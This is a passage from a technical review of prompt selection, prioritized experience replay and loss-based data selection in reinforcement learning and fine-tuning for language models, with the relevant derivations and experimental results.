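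Fatemi tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 mathematics problems, training for 250 steps on four problems at a time. The prioritized model scored higher than one trained with uniform sampling at almost every evaluation, both on MATH-500 and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Fatemi calls the experiment a proof of concept and did not repeat it with different random seeds. In runs that continued past 250 steps, performance fluctuated and seemed to level off.

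As a side effect, the starting priority of 0.2 kept more than 600 of the 1,000 problems from ever coming up, while the uniform sampler went through the whole set once. The prioritized model practiced on the rest an average of at least two and a half times each. Skipping so many problems may have helped at first, because over 60% of the dataset was nearly or completely unsolvable for this model. Fatemi suspects that seeing so few problems contributed to the later plateau.

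Prioritized selection can also make updates larger, and Fatemi warns that learning rates tuned for uniform sampling may then be too high. Both models used the same learning rate. Part of the early lead could therefore have come from faster learning in general, which uniform sampling might match with a higher learning rate.

### A comparison at equal cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility and several of the selection rules. They mainly studied dense rewards, which score the steps of a solution separately, so they had good reason to count the tokens each method generated. One such reward was 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of generated tokens.

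The researchers applied the same accounting to prompt selection. Each run had a fixed budget of generated tokens, including those in discarded rollouts (12.25 million tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B). They trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numeric answers, using eight prompts and eight rollouts per prompt at each step. They measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over eight attempts at each. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before running each study.

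Their main selection rule follows Prompt Curriculum Learning. At each step, the trainer draws 24 candidate prompts, predicts the pass rate of each from the model's internal activations, and keeps the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two others at random. The predictions come from a linear regression, so scoring the candidates takes one pass through the model and generates no tokens. The control draws 24 candidates in the same way but keeps eight at random.

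The table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary GRPO at the same token budget, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Selection rule | Model | Change | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted pass rate near 50% | Qwen3-0.6B | +1.7 (1.2 to 2.1) | 54 |
| Predicted pass rate near 50% | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.1) | 60 |
| Prompt's own history | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) | 36 |
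| Random choice of candidates | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) | 36 |
| Recent average for the prompt's difficulty level | Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | +0.2 (−1.1 to 1.5) | 12 |
| DAPO's dynamic sampling | Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B | −1.8 (−2.7 to −0.8) | 12 |

Estimating each prompt's pass rate separately helped, but giving every prompt the model's recent average for its difficulty level in the dataset did not. DAPO's filtering lost accuracy because the discarded groups counted toward the budget. Selecting by predicted pass rate gained 2.3 points on the same two models and problems. The DAPO result is a secondary comparison from 12 pairs of runs on small models, and it covers only the filtering step of the recipe. It is compatible with the improvement Zheng and colleagues saw from dynamic sampling, since they matched training batch size rather than the number of rollouts.

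Prediction produced small gains on two of the six models, and the other four showed no significant gain on the main set of problems. Scoring the candidates made training 9% to 14% longer, and at equal training time the two gains fell to 1.0 and 0.5 points. The tests covered only mathematics and models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### When selection helped

The accuracy gains don't seem to come simply from having more mixed groups, which is the usual argument for prompts near 50%. At the standard learning rate, selection raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy improved in only some settings, and those were not the ones where the share rose most.

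The average difficulty of the candidate prompts did predict a gain. Selection helped where their average predicted pass rate was below 50%. In those settings, choosing prompts near 50% means choosing easier ones than a random draw would give, whereas it means choosing harder ones where the average is above 50%.

Singh and colleagues noticed this pattern after their early studies and then tested it in new ones. Five of their six predictions held, but four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common outcome. The wrong prediction was that Llama-3.2-1B would improve, and they found no significant improvement.

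The most direct test changed only the target, from 50% to 25%. This lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which removed the gain on both. With a target of 85%, Qwen3-0.6B scored 2.4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, at least as good as with the usual 50%.

This result fits poorly with p(1 − p) as a measure of a prompt's usefulness. The formula gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.25 a priority of 0.188, and one with a pass rate of 0.85 only 0.128, yet targeting a pass rate of 0.85 worked better. Few candidates may have had pass rates near 0.85, so the rule probably selected the easiest prompts available, but p(1 − p) doesn't explain why those would be best.

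Selection mostly helped the models improve faster early in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead over ordinary GRPO peaked at 2.6 points less than a fifth of the way through the training budget, then shrank to 0.8. With selection, both models reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy using 78% of the tokens. When Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long, the lead fell to 0.5 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

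Raising the learning rate worked about as well as selecting prompts. Doubling it improved ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B by 1.9 points, which erased the difference from selection. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate reduced accuracy, but starting at double the rate and lowering it to zero brought ordinary GRPO within half a point of selection. Fatemi's early lead may have the same explanation. That dataset was also hard for the model on average, a condition under which Singh and colleagues would expect selection to help.

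### The goal behind an advantage rule

Selecting prompts also changes the goal of training. The natural goal is a high average pass rate, where a gain of one percentage point counts equally on every prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that common training methods optimize for other goals, even when they sample prompts uniformly.

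The gradient of a prompt's pass rate p, written ∇p, is the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. Davis and Recht prove that if a rollout's advantage depends only on its own right-or-wrong reward and the number of other correct rollouts in the group, the expected update for the prompt is ∇p times a weight that depends only on p. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function h(p) whose slope is the weight. So training maximizes the average of h(p) over the prompts, and the choice of advantages determines h.

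Subtracting the group's average without dividing does not change the natural goal. In a group of eight, if s of the other seven rollouts are correct, a rollout has an advantage of 1 − (s + 1)/8 if it is right and −s/8 if it is wrong. The difference is 7/8 for every s, so the weight is constant and h is proportional to p.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the weight approximately 1/√(p(1 − p)) in large groups and h(p) close to arcsin(√p). This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives extra weight to progress on very hard and very easy prompts. If training uses only the correct rollouts and gives each prompt's set the same total weight, h(p) is close to log p, which is steepest near 0, so progress on the hardest prompts gets the most weight.

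Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. They point out that a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the best possible solution, would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt under any of them. The choice of function matters when training stops earlier, or when improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others.

If we ignore any penalties added to the reward, discarding unanimous groups doesn't change the goal. These groups have zero advantages, so they would not have moved the model. Removing them changes the size and noise of the update but not its average direction. Xiong and colleagues argue that DAPO biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty, but the filter adds no such bias compared with plain GRPO, which gets nothing from those groups either. Skipping prompts before generation can change the goal, because some of the skipped prompts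 would have given mixed results.

### Weights in the sampling or in the gradient

Xiong and colleagues treat the total weight on a prompt as the product of how many rollouts it gets and how much each rollout counts in the gradient. Only this product affects the goal, so a trainer can get a particular h in more than one way. For the goal log p, the weight is 1/p, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.04 needs 6.25 times the weight of one at 0.25. The trainer could generate 6.25 times as many rollouts for it, multiply each rollout's weight in the gradient by 6.25, or multiply both by 2.5.

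Sampling more rollouts for a hard prompt makes a learning signal more likely, while increasing the prompt's weight does not. At a pass rate of 0.02, eight rollouts have a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If all eight fail, their advantages are zero, and a larger weight leaves them at zero. With 32 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 48%.

Reinforce-Ada therefore applies at least part of the weighting by varying how many rollouts it samples for each prompt. One version estimates pass rates and generates more rollouts for harder prompts. Another keeps generating until it has enough correct rollouts, or enough of both correct and incorrect ones. Getting one correct rollout from a prompt with pass rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, so this rule gives harder prompts more rollouts without estimating p.

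Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 600 steps with each method. Average accuracy was 45.3% for GRPO with four rollouts per prompt, 45.9% for DAPO, and 47.6% for the version of Reinforce-Ada that keeps sampling until it has both right and wrong answers. That version generated up to 32 rollouts per prompt but trained on only four of them.

Each step of that version took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with four rollouts, so the comparison did not give the two methods equal training time. GRPO with 16 rollouts reached 47.3%, 0.3 points below that version. Xiong and colleagues report that their method generated fewer rollouts than this larger GRPO run, and that saving is a better argument for the method than the 0.3-point lead.

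### The goal that p(1 − p) sets

The same reasoning shows what happens when a trainer samples prompts in proportion to p(1 − p). The result in this part is a derivation from Davis and Recht's formula, and no experiment has measured it directly. Without the division, the advantages have a constant weight, so the sampling supplies the only weight that varies from prompt to prompt. The slope of h is then p(1 − p), and integrating gives

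h(p) = p²/2 − p³/3

This rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1/6 at p = 1. The derivation assumes that the priorities reflect current pass rates. Random error in the priorities has little effect on average. If the model hasn't changed since it last attempted a prompt, a priority calculated from eight rollouts averages 7/8 of its true value, and this factor cancels out because it is the same for every prompt.

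Raising a pass rate from 0.98 to 1 increases h by 0.00020, which is 0.12% of the total available. Under uniform sampling, the same improvement is 2% of the total available. The table compares this improvement with one of the same size in the middle of the range of pass rates, for groups of eight rollouts.

| Sampling | Advantages | From 0.49 to 0.51 | From 0.98 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No division | 2.0% | 2.0% |
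| Uniform | Divided by standard deviation | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| In proportion to p(1 − p) | No division | 3.0% | 0.12% |
| In proportion to p(1 − p) | Divided by standard deviation | 2.8% | 0.15% |

All four goals are symmetrical, so raising a pass rate from 0 to 0.02 is worth the same as raising it from 0.98 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation can't make up for the sampling, partly because at a pass rate of 0.98, 85% of groups of eight have no wrong answer. With very large groups and uniform sampling, going from 0.98 to 1 would be worth 9.0% of the total value of going from 0 to 1.

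This goal gives little weight to reliability. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 98% to 100% counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 50.08%. That weighting may be sensible for practice problems in mathematics, where the trainer wants new skills, but it is a poor choice for a task on which the model must almost never fail.

The goal also favors concentrating on a few prompts while pass rates are low, because h gets steeper up to p = 0.5. Suppose training can either bring one prompt to a pass rate of 0.5 and leave another at 0, or bring both to 0.25. The average pass rate is the same, but the first option gives 50% of one prompt's maximum, while the second gives about 16% for each prompt, or 31% in total.

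These effects are so strong partly because p(1 − p) affects a prompt's influence twice. The gradient ∇p already contains this factor, since a pass rate near 0 or 1 is hard to change, and prioritized sampling multiplies by it again. Under uniform sampling, a prompt with one success in a group of eight has 44% of the influence of an evenly split one. Prioritized sampling reduces this to 19%.

Taking only the highest priorities, as Fatemi's scheduler does outside its random batches, is more extreme. Suppose a trainer draws only prompts with pass rates between 3/8 and 5/8, all equally often. Without the division, h rises in a straight line between these two values and is flat everywhere else, so raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.7 to 1 does not increase h. In the actual scheduler, the cutoff moves as the model learns and other prompts reach the top of the heap.

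Mixing in random batches restores some value to improvements on prompts outside the band. If a quarter of the prompts are in the band and one batch in eight is drawn uniformly from all prompts, a prompt outside the band is sampled 1/29 as often as one inside. Raising a pass rate from 0.98 to 1 is then worth 0.25% of the total. About 91% of the model's practice still goes to problems it gets right about half the time.

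## What happens when old rollouts are replayed by priority?

Fatemi's scheduler returns to old problems, but the model generates new answers each time. A trainer can also store the answers and train on them again, as DQN did with its transitions. This saves the compute needed to generate new answers, but language models change quickly during training, so a stored answer may soon be one the model would no longer give.

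### Why trainers discard rollouts

DQN can learn from old experience because a transition records what followed a move, which helps the agent estimate the move's value no matter which version of the agent made it. GRPO doesn't estimate values, and its updates assume that the current model wrote the responses. Yang and colleagues note that other reinforcement learning usually solves this problem with actor-critic methods whose critic is trained on old data, but that this approach remains unexplored for language models.

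A stored advantage also goes out of date. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight was correct and received an advantage of +0.875. If the model now solves that problem seven times out of eight, a correct answer would get an advantage of only +0.125, so the stored value is seven times too large. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, point out that a trainer can't refresh the advantage without regenerating the whole group, which would cancel the saving from replay.

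Discarding rollouts is most wasteful when they involve searches or tools. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Zeng and colleagues, gives the example of a model that learns to answer questions with a search engine. With 128 questions, eight rollouts each and up to five searches per rollout, one training step can require 5,120 searches. Generating rollouts often takes more than 70% of training time. If it takes exactly 70%, following each update on fresh rollouts with two updates on stored ones cuts the average time per update by 47%.

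Cheaper updates save money only if the model still learns enough from them. *ReFlow* (2026), which describes a training system built around replay, warns that replay alone does not guarantee better end-to-end performance.

### Staleness and effective sample size

Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary prioritized replay fails on language models because its priorities go stale. A rollout given a high priority early in training keeps that priority, so the trainer continues to sample it even after the model has changed. Their method, FreshPER, lowers each rollout's priority as the rollout ages.

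The derivation starts from the importance ratio ρ, which is the probability of a rollout under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Weighting old rollouts by ρ corrects for the change in the model, whereas the weights in ordinary prioritized replay correct for uneven sampling. As the two models diverge, a few rollouts get very large ratios and most get ratios near zero. The effective sample size measures the loss:

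effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of ρ)

With a variance of 3, for example, 100 old rollouts carry as much information as 25 new ones.

The ratio averages 1 over the old model's rollouts, so 1 + variance of ρ equals the average of ρ². The logarithm of that average is a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is never smaller than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It follows that

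effective sample size ≤ n × exp(−KL)

A KL divergence of 1 leaves at most 37 effective rollouts out of 100, and a divergence of 3 leaves at most 5. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.003 per token comes to 3 in a 1,000-token response. Most trainers avoid extreme ratios by applying the correction to each token separately and limiting its size, which introduces some bias.

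Up to this point the derivation is exact. The heuristic step is to assume that the KL divergence grows in proportion to age, as c × Δ, where Δ is the number of training steps since the rollout and c is a constant. Ma and colleagues then replace 1/c with a constant τ that they tune by hand:

priority = original priority × exp(−Δ/τ)

With the default of τ = 500, a priority halves every 347 steps. The assumption that KL divergence grows steadily with age is rough. For small changes, it grows with the square of the distance the parameters have moved, so a run of updates in the same direction would make it grow faster than linearly with age.

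### What FreshPER achieved

Ma and colleagues compared training without replay, with prioritized replay, and with FreshPER. Both replay methods made two updates on stored rollouts after each update on fresh ones. The original priority was the reward's absolute value plus a small constant. The table gives each run's best score.

| Task | Model size | No replay | Plain prioritized replay | FreshPER |
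|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a search engine | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban box puzzle, simple | 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban box puzzle, hard | 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake navigation, text | 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake navigation, images | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

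Sokoban scores run from −1 to 3, and the other scores are success rates. Plain prioritized replay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks, though only negligibly on hard Sokoban. FreshPER did best on all seven, with large gains on three and gains of under one percentage point on two. On two easier control tasks, a grid walk and grade-school arithmetic, all three methods scored near the maximum.

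Each result comes from one training run, and the noise looks larger than the smallest gains. On the text version of FrozenLake, FreshPER peaks at 0.305 in the paper's main results but at 0.266 with τ = 500 in a separate test of the decay constant. The second figure is below the score without replay.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of age, because plain prioritized replay used importance weights to correct for uneven sampling and the default FreshPER did not, according to the paper's configuration table. A test on simple Sokoban avoids this problem by changing only τ. The peak score was 2.30 at τ = 500, 1.50 at τ = 1,000 and −0.90 at τ = 1,500.

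That is a large effect for a small change in sampling. Sampling raises priorities to the power 0.6, which weakens the decay. If age is measured in the same steps as the run length, the oldest rollouts after 400 steps are still 62% as likely to be sampled as new ones with the same reward at τ = 500, and 85% as likely at τ = 1,500. Either learning on this task is very sensitive to old data, or chance accounts for some of the difference. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would help to tell which.

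### A ten-step memory

Yoo and colleagues set a much stricter limit, deleting every rollout older than ten training steps. Each update uses all the fresh rollouts with a nonzero advantage and adds half as many stored ones, so old data never displaces new data. The buffer stores individual rollouts instead of whole groups, and the trainer draws them according to the size of their advantage.

The next table gives average results on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs. Accuracy is the average over all attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts, with k = 8 on one benchmark and 16 on the others.

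| Model size | Accuracy: no replay | Accuracy: simple replay | Accuracy: full method | Pass@k: no replay | Pass@k: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 21.3% | 22.5% |
| 1.7B | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| 4B | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 48.9% |

Simple replay draws whole groups with equal probability from a single pool of fresh and stored rollouts. It has the same ten-step age limit, so that limit alone did not make replay worthwhile. The full method gained 1.7 points at 4B, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 2.3. A single 8B run with a smaller batch gained only 0.1 points.

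Single runs on the 1.7B model give some idea of which parts matter. Raising the age limit for stored rollouts from 10 to 60 steps lowered accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, slightly below training without replay. Sampling stored rollouts uniformly instead of by priority, with everything else unchanged, gave 16.2%, so priority added 0.4 points of accuracy. It also added 3.4 points of pass@k.

Stronger prioritization did not reliably improve results. The method samples rollouts in proportion to the square root of the advantage's size. Sampling in direct proportion to the size itself reduced accuracy to 16.0% and pass@k from 32.4% to 27.4%, about the level without replay. But with twice as many stored rollouts, direct proportion gave 16.5% accuracy and 30.7% pass@k. These results are too uneven to show how strong the priority should be.

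This design makes more use of each rollout but does not generate fewer rollouts per step. For the 4B model, each step took 24% longer because the model trained on more tokens. When Yoo and colleagues compared runs trained on the same number of tokens, the accuracy gain on the four competition benchmarks was 0.75 points.

### Trading staleness against cost

Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, ask how much to reuse rollouts when generating them takes a lot of compute. Some processors generate rollouts and add them to a fixed-size buffer, where new rollouts replace the oldest. Other processors train on random samples from the buffer, with no priority in the basic version.

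*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the study, gives a formula for the compute used per unit of training. If generating a rollout takes μ times as much compute as training on it, using each rollout once takes 1 + μ. With W processors generating and T training, replay reduces this to 1 + W/T. The baseline has six processors generating and two training, which avoids idle time if μ = 3. Moving one processor from generation to training lowers the compute from 4 to 2.67, a reduction of a third, and each rollout gets used 1.8 times on average.

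The saving has a price in noisier updates. The study bounds the noise by

s × (1/B + 1/N + r/R)

where B is the number of rollouts in an update, N is the size of the buffer, R is the number of new rollouts per step, and r reflects the correlation between stored rollouts. The factor s is the noise from a single rollout, and it grows with N/R, the number of steps a rollout stays in the buffer. A larger buffer therefore offers more variety but older data. Minimizing the noise for a given compute budget gives the best amount of reuse:

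B/R = √( μ / (r + R/N) )

If generation takes four times as much compute and everything else stays the same, the trainer should reuse rollouts twice as much. Using each rollout once is optimal only when generation takes little compute.

In experiments on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, a well-chosen replay buffer cut the compute used to generate rollouts by up to 40% without losing accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that replay can save compute, but the experiments sampled uniformly from the buffer, with no preference for high-error examples.

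A trainer can also measure staleness directly. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) runs each candidate group through the current model, calculates how far the log probabilities of its tokens have moved, and rejects the group if the average squared change is too large. This takes one pass and generates no text. On search tasks, the average score was 35.8%, against 35.5% for simple replay, a difference Park and Chang consider within the noise. The gap in the best of 32 attempts was larger, at 48.8% against 46.2%.

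### Successes, failures or both

Replaying a rollout repeats its behavior as well as its problem, and the choice of priority determines which behavior is repeated. When rewards are 0 or 1, FreshPER's priority mostly selects successes, because a failure gets only the small constant. In Sokoban, where rewards can be negative, it also selects rollouts with large negative rewards. Among rollouts of the same age, one with a reward of 3 is about 1.9 times as likely to be replayed as one with a reward of −1, and those with rewards near zero are rarely replayed. The priority measures how far the reward was from zero, which can differ from how wrong the model's prediction was.

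In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) replay only successes. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps, had it answer every question 64 times, and stored the answers that a checker marked correct. They then restarted training from the original model, combining 16 fresh rollouts for each question with two stored successes chosen at random. RLEP does this for every question, unlike methods that intervene only on the hardest ones.

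Stored correct answers matter most where the new model fails. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, adding two stored correct ones raises the group's average reward from 0 to 0.11. After division by the standard deviation, each stored answer has an advantage of +2.83 and each fresh one −0.35. Training then pulls the model toward solutions it did not find itself.

Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024, from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023, another competition. The new run matched the baseline's best AIME 2024 score after 135 steps instead of 380. That comparison doesn't count the 400 steps of the first run or the 64 answers per question, so RLEP saves compute only if several later runs can share the stored answers. Adding failed answers to the store made no measurable difference. Zhang and colleagues think mistakes vary too much between models and stages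 of training for old ones to be useful.

The rule of Yoo and colleagues treats rare successes and rare failures alike. In a group of eight rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure −2.65, while the other seven each have an advantage of 0.38 with the opposite sign. The proportion of rare successes to rare failures depends on how hard the problems are. Before training, the 4B model produced one success in eight on 19.0% of prompts and one failure in eight on 0.2%, so the rare rollout would be a success in 99% of the highest-priority groups. For the 8B model the share was 86%. It should fall further as a model improves and its failures become rarer.

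Uniform replay, as Arnal and colleagues use it, samples correct and incorrect rollouts in proportion to their share of the buffer. One of their variants reserves part of the buffer for correct rollouts, and according to *RL Experience Replay*, the model then learns more efficiently from old data.

Park and Chang come closest to choosing by error. They replay whole groups of right and wrong answers, ranked by how much room the model has to improve. A token in a correct answer counts for one minus its probability, and a token in a wrong answer counts for its probability. Groups with unlikely correct answers or confident wrong ones are therefore replayed first.

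### Effects beyond accuracy

A model that keeps training on its own successes might settle on a few ways of answering. One sign would be falling entropy in its token probabilities. Neither FreshPER nor RLEP reports measurements of entropy or diversity under replay. Ma and colleagues switched off a bonus for high entropy in some experiments because, they say, the buffer already provides enough variety, but they did not measure it.

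Replay seemed to help in the studies that measured entropy. Arnal and colleagues report that it preserved entropy and improved pass@k more than single-attempt accuracy. Park and Chang compared mathematics runs at similar training scores and found that entropy collapsed later with replay than without it. Both designs replay failures as well as successes, so these results don't show what happens when a trainer stores only correct answers.

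Replay can also stabilize a run that would otherwise fail. In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B with a method that favors stored correct solutions. Ordinary training collapsed, while replay let the model keep learning from correct answers it had found by luck early on. Results were best when stored rollouts made up half of the batch.

Yoo and colleagues reported response length but not entropy. In the 4B model, replay lengthened correct answers by 6%, to an average of 1,110 tokens, and shortened wrong answers by 15%, to an average of 7,546. They suggest that replay reinforces rare correct solutions to hard problems, which tend to be long, and suppresses rare failures on easy ones. This explanation is a conjecture, because they didn't replay successes and failures separately.

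## Does selection by error favour mislabelled and random examples?

Wrong or random labels can keep an example's error high long after the model has learned the rest of the data. A trainer that always selects the worst-predicted examples should therefore select such examples more often as training goes on. The clearest measurements come from supervised learning, where researchers can corrupt a known share of the labels and count how often a method selects the corrupted examples.

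### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, propose selecting examples by reducible loss, which is the current model's loss on an example minus the loss of a reference model trained on other data. Suppose a trainer has time to train on only one of these three examples.

| Example | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Reducible loss |
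|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Selecting by loss favours the examples that the current model predicts worst, which can include mislabelled and random ones. If a reference model trained on other data does almost as badly on an example, that data doesn't help to predict its label, which is probably wrong or random. Selecting by reducible loss, the current model's loss minus the reference model's, favours examples that the current model predicts badly but the reference model predicts well without having seen them. Neither method favours examples that the current model already knows.

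The score comes from asking which example would most reduce the loss on a holdout set, meaning data set aside from training. Trying out every candidate would take far too long. For an ideal Bayesian learner, though, Bayes' rule shows that training on an example lowers the total holdout loss by exactly

(loss on the example now) − (loss on the example after also learning the holdout set)

An example therefore gives as much information about the holdout set as the holdout set gives about the example. If the label is purely random, that amount is zero on average.

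The practical method, RHO-LOSS, uses approximations because neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners. It trains the reference model, which can be much smaller than the main model, only once and only on the holdout set. At each step it draws 320 examples at random, scores them, and trains the main model on the 32 with the highest scores. In a test on handwritten digits, the rankings with all the approximations had a correlation of only 0.51 with those from the most faithful version the researchers could run.

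With 20% of labels corrupted on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training reached 88.6% accuracy when the reference model stayed fixed and 86.1% when it was updated on the selected examples. Updating lowered accuracy because the reference model got worse and the trainer selected more corrupted labels late in training.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Mindermann and colleagues randomly switched 10% of the labels in three image datasets. Selecting by loss or gradient norm picked far more mislabelled examples than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS picked fewer. The table gives final accuracy.

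| Dataset | Labels | Uniform | Highest loss | Largest gradient | Gradient with importance weights | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 87% | 90% | 61% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% random | 85% | 28% | 23% | 84% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 54% | 42% | 42% | 55% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% random | 50% | 4% | 4% | 48% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | Original | 80% | 36% | 50% | 82% | 83% |
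| CINIC-10 | 10% random | 78% | 16% | 16% | 79% | 82% |

On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, selecting by loss beat uniform sampling by 3 points. With one label in ten switched, it fell to 28%, while uniform sampling lost only 2 points. Part of the reason is that when 10% of labels are wrong, a draw of 320 candidates contains 32 wrong labels on average, exactly enough to fill the training batch. A model good enough to give every wrong label a high loss would then train on almost nothing else. Weaker selection should do less damage. Selecting by loss also did badly on the other two datasets with their original labels, so noise is not its only problem.

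Importance weights prevented the collapse. Selection by gradient norm with these weights finished within 2 points of uniform sampling on all three corrupted datasets.

The researchers also tested more realistic noise on handwritten digits. In one test they relabeled half the examples in easily confused classes, for instance calling a 2 a 5. In another they used ambiguous digits. Selecting by loss sped up learning on the original digits but did worse under every kind of noise, whereas RHO-LOSS still performed well. But this protection depends on the holdout data. If the same annotators make the same mistake there, the reference model learns it too, and RHO-LOSS then treats the mistake as worth learning.

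A high reference loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the reference model also does badly on rare examples. In a test with 80 uncommon classes, RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer examples from those classes than uniform sampling did.

The largest gain came on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs scraped from the web, with unreliable labels. Averaged over several network designs, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. With one standard network, it reached a final accuracy of 72%, against 70% for uniform sampling and 65% for selecting by loss, even though the reference model was only 62% accurate. Computation fell by a factor of only 2.7, because the trainer scores ten candidates for every example it uses.

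### The result at equal compute

That gap between steps and computation matters if the aim is to save money. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, an older language model, on fixed time budgets. They counted the time spent scoring examples but not the time spent on the reference model. They also set each run's learning-rate schedule to end when the budget did, because a baseline stopped halfway through its schedule looks worse than it is. The scores below are averages on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

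| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Favoring high loss | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| RHO-LOSS | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 |

Neither selection method beat ordinary training. Scoring time doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers repeated the 12-hour comparison with an equal number of updates and didn't count scoring time, RHO-LOSS reached a slightly lower validation loss than ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21) but still did worse on GLUE. With scoring time included, the RHO-LOSS run would have taken 5.3 times as long as ordinary training.

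Kaddour and colleagues did not corrupt any labels, so their result does not contradict the noise experiments. It is evidence against Mindermann and colleagues' hope that reducible loss would speed up pretraining on web text. Reducible loss looks more useful for avoiding bad labels than for improving training on ordinary data.

### Trusted examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning is a more promising use, since the datasets are smaller and a developer can often check a few thousand examples. In *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid training a separate reference model by computing the loss on each training example twice, once normally and once with three similar trusted examples in the prompt. They use the difference as an estimate of the reducible loss. If the trusted examples make a response much easier to predict,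 the response probably resembles them.

The method then rescales the scores in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and multiplies each example's update by its rescaled score. If A, B and C made up a whole batch, their weights would be 1, 0 and 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on bad data by corrupting 40% of the worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They deleted reasoning steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from a weaker model. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

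| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Original solutions | 81.9% | 83.3% |
| 40% corrupted, equal weights | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| 40% corrupted, RHO-LOSS weights | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| 40% corrupted, in-context weights | 80.0% | 83.0% |

Training on the corrupted solutions with equal weights left both models much worse than no fine-tuning. The in-context weights recovered 27 of the 29 points that Llama lost to corruption. Most of that recovery came from avoiding damage, since the weighted run gained 4.7 points over no fine-tuning. Training on the original solutions gained 6.6.

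The same approach works for DPO by treating a preference pair and its label as one example. Across supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a variant of DPO, a judge model preferred the weighted models to ordinary ones in 61% to 94% of comparisons. It preferred them to models trained with RHO-LOSS weights in 45.5% to 56.7% of comparisons, close to a tie. The judge was asked which response was closer to a target answer, so these figures measure how well the models imitate the trusted data more than they measure quality. In-context scoring added 1.5% to training time, compared with about 10% for RHO-LOSS.

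By default, the method computes its scores only once, before training, so it can reject bad data but can't respond to what the model learns later. It also needs a trusted holdout set. Zhang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning would take much more computation, because the model keeps generating new responses that would all need scores.

### Reducible loss in replay

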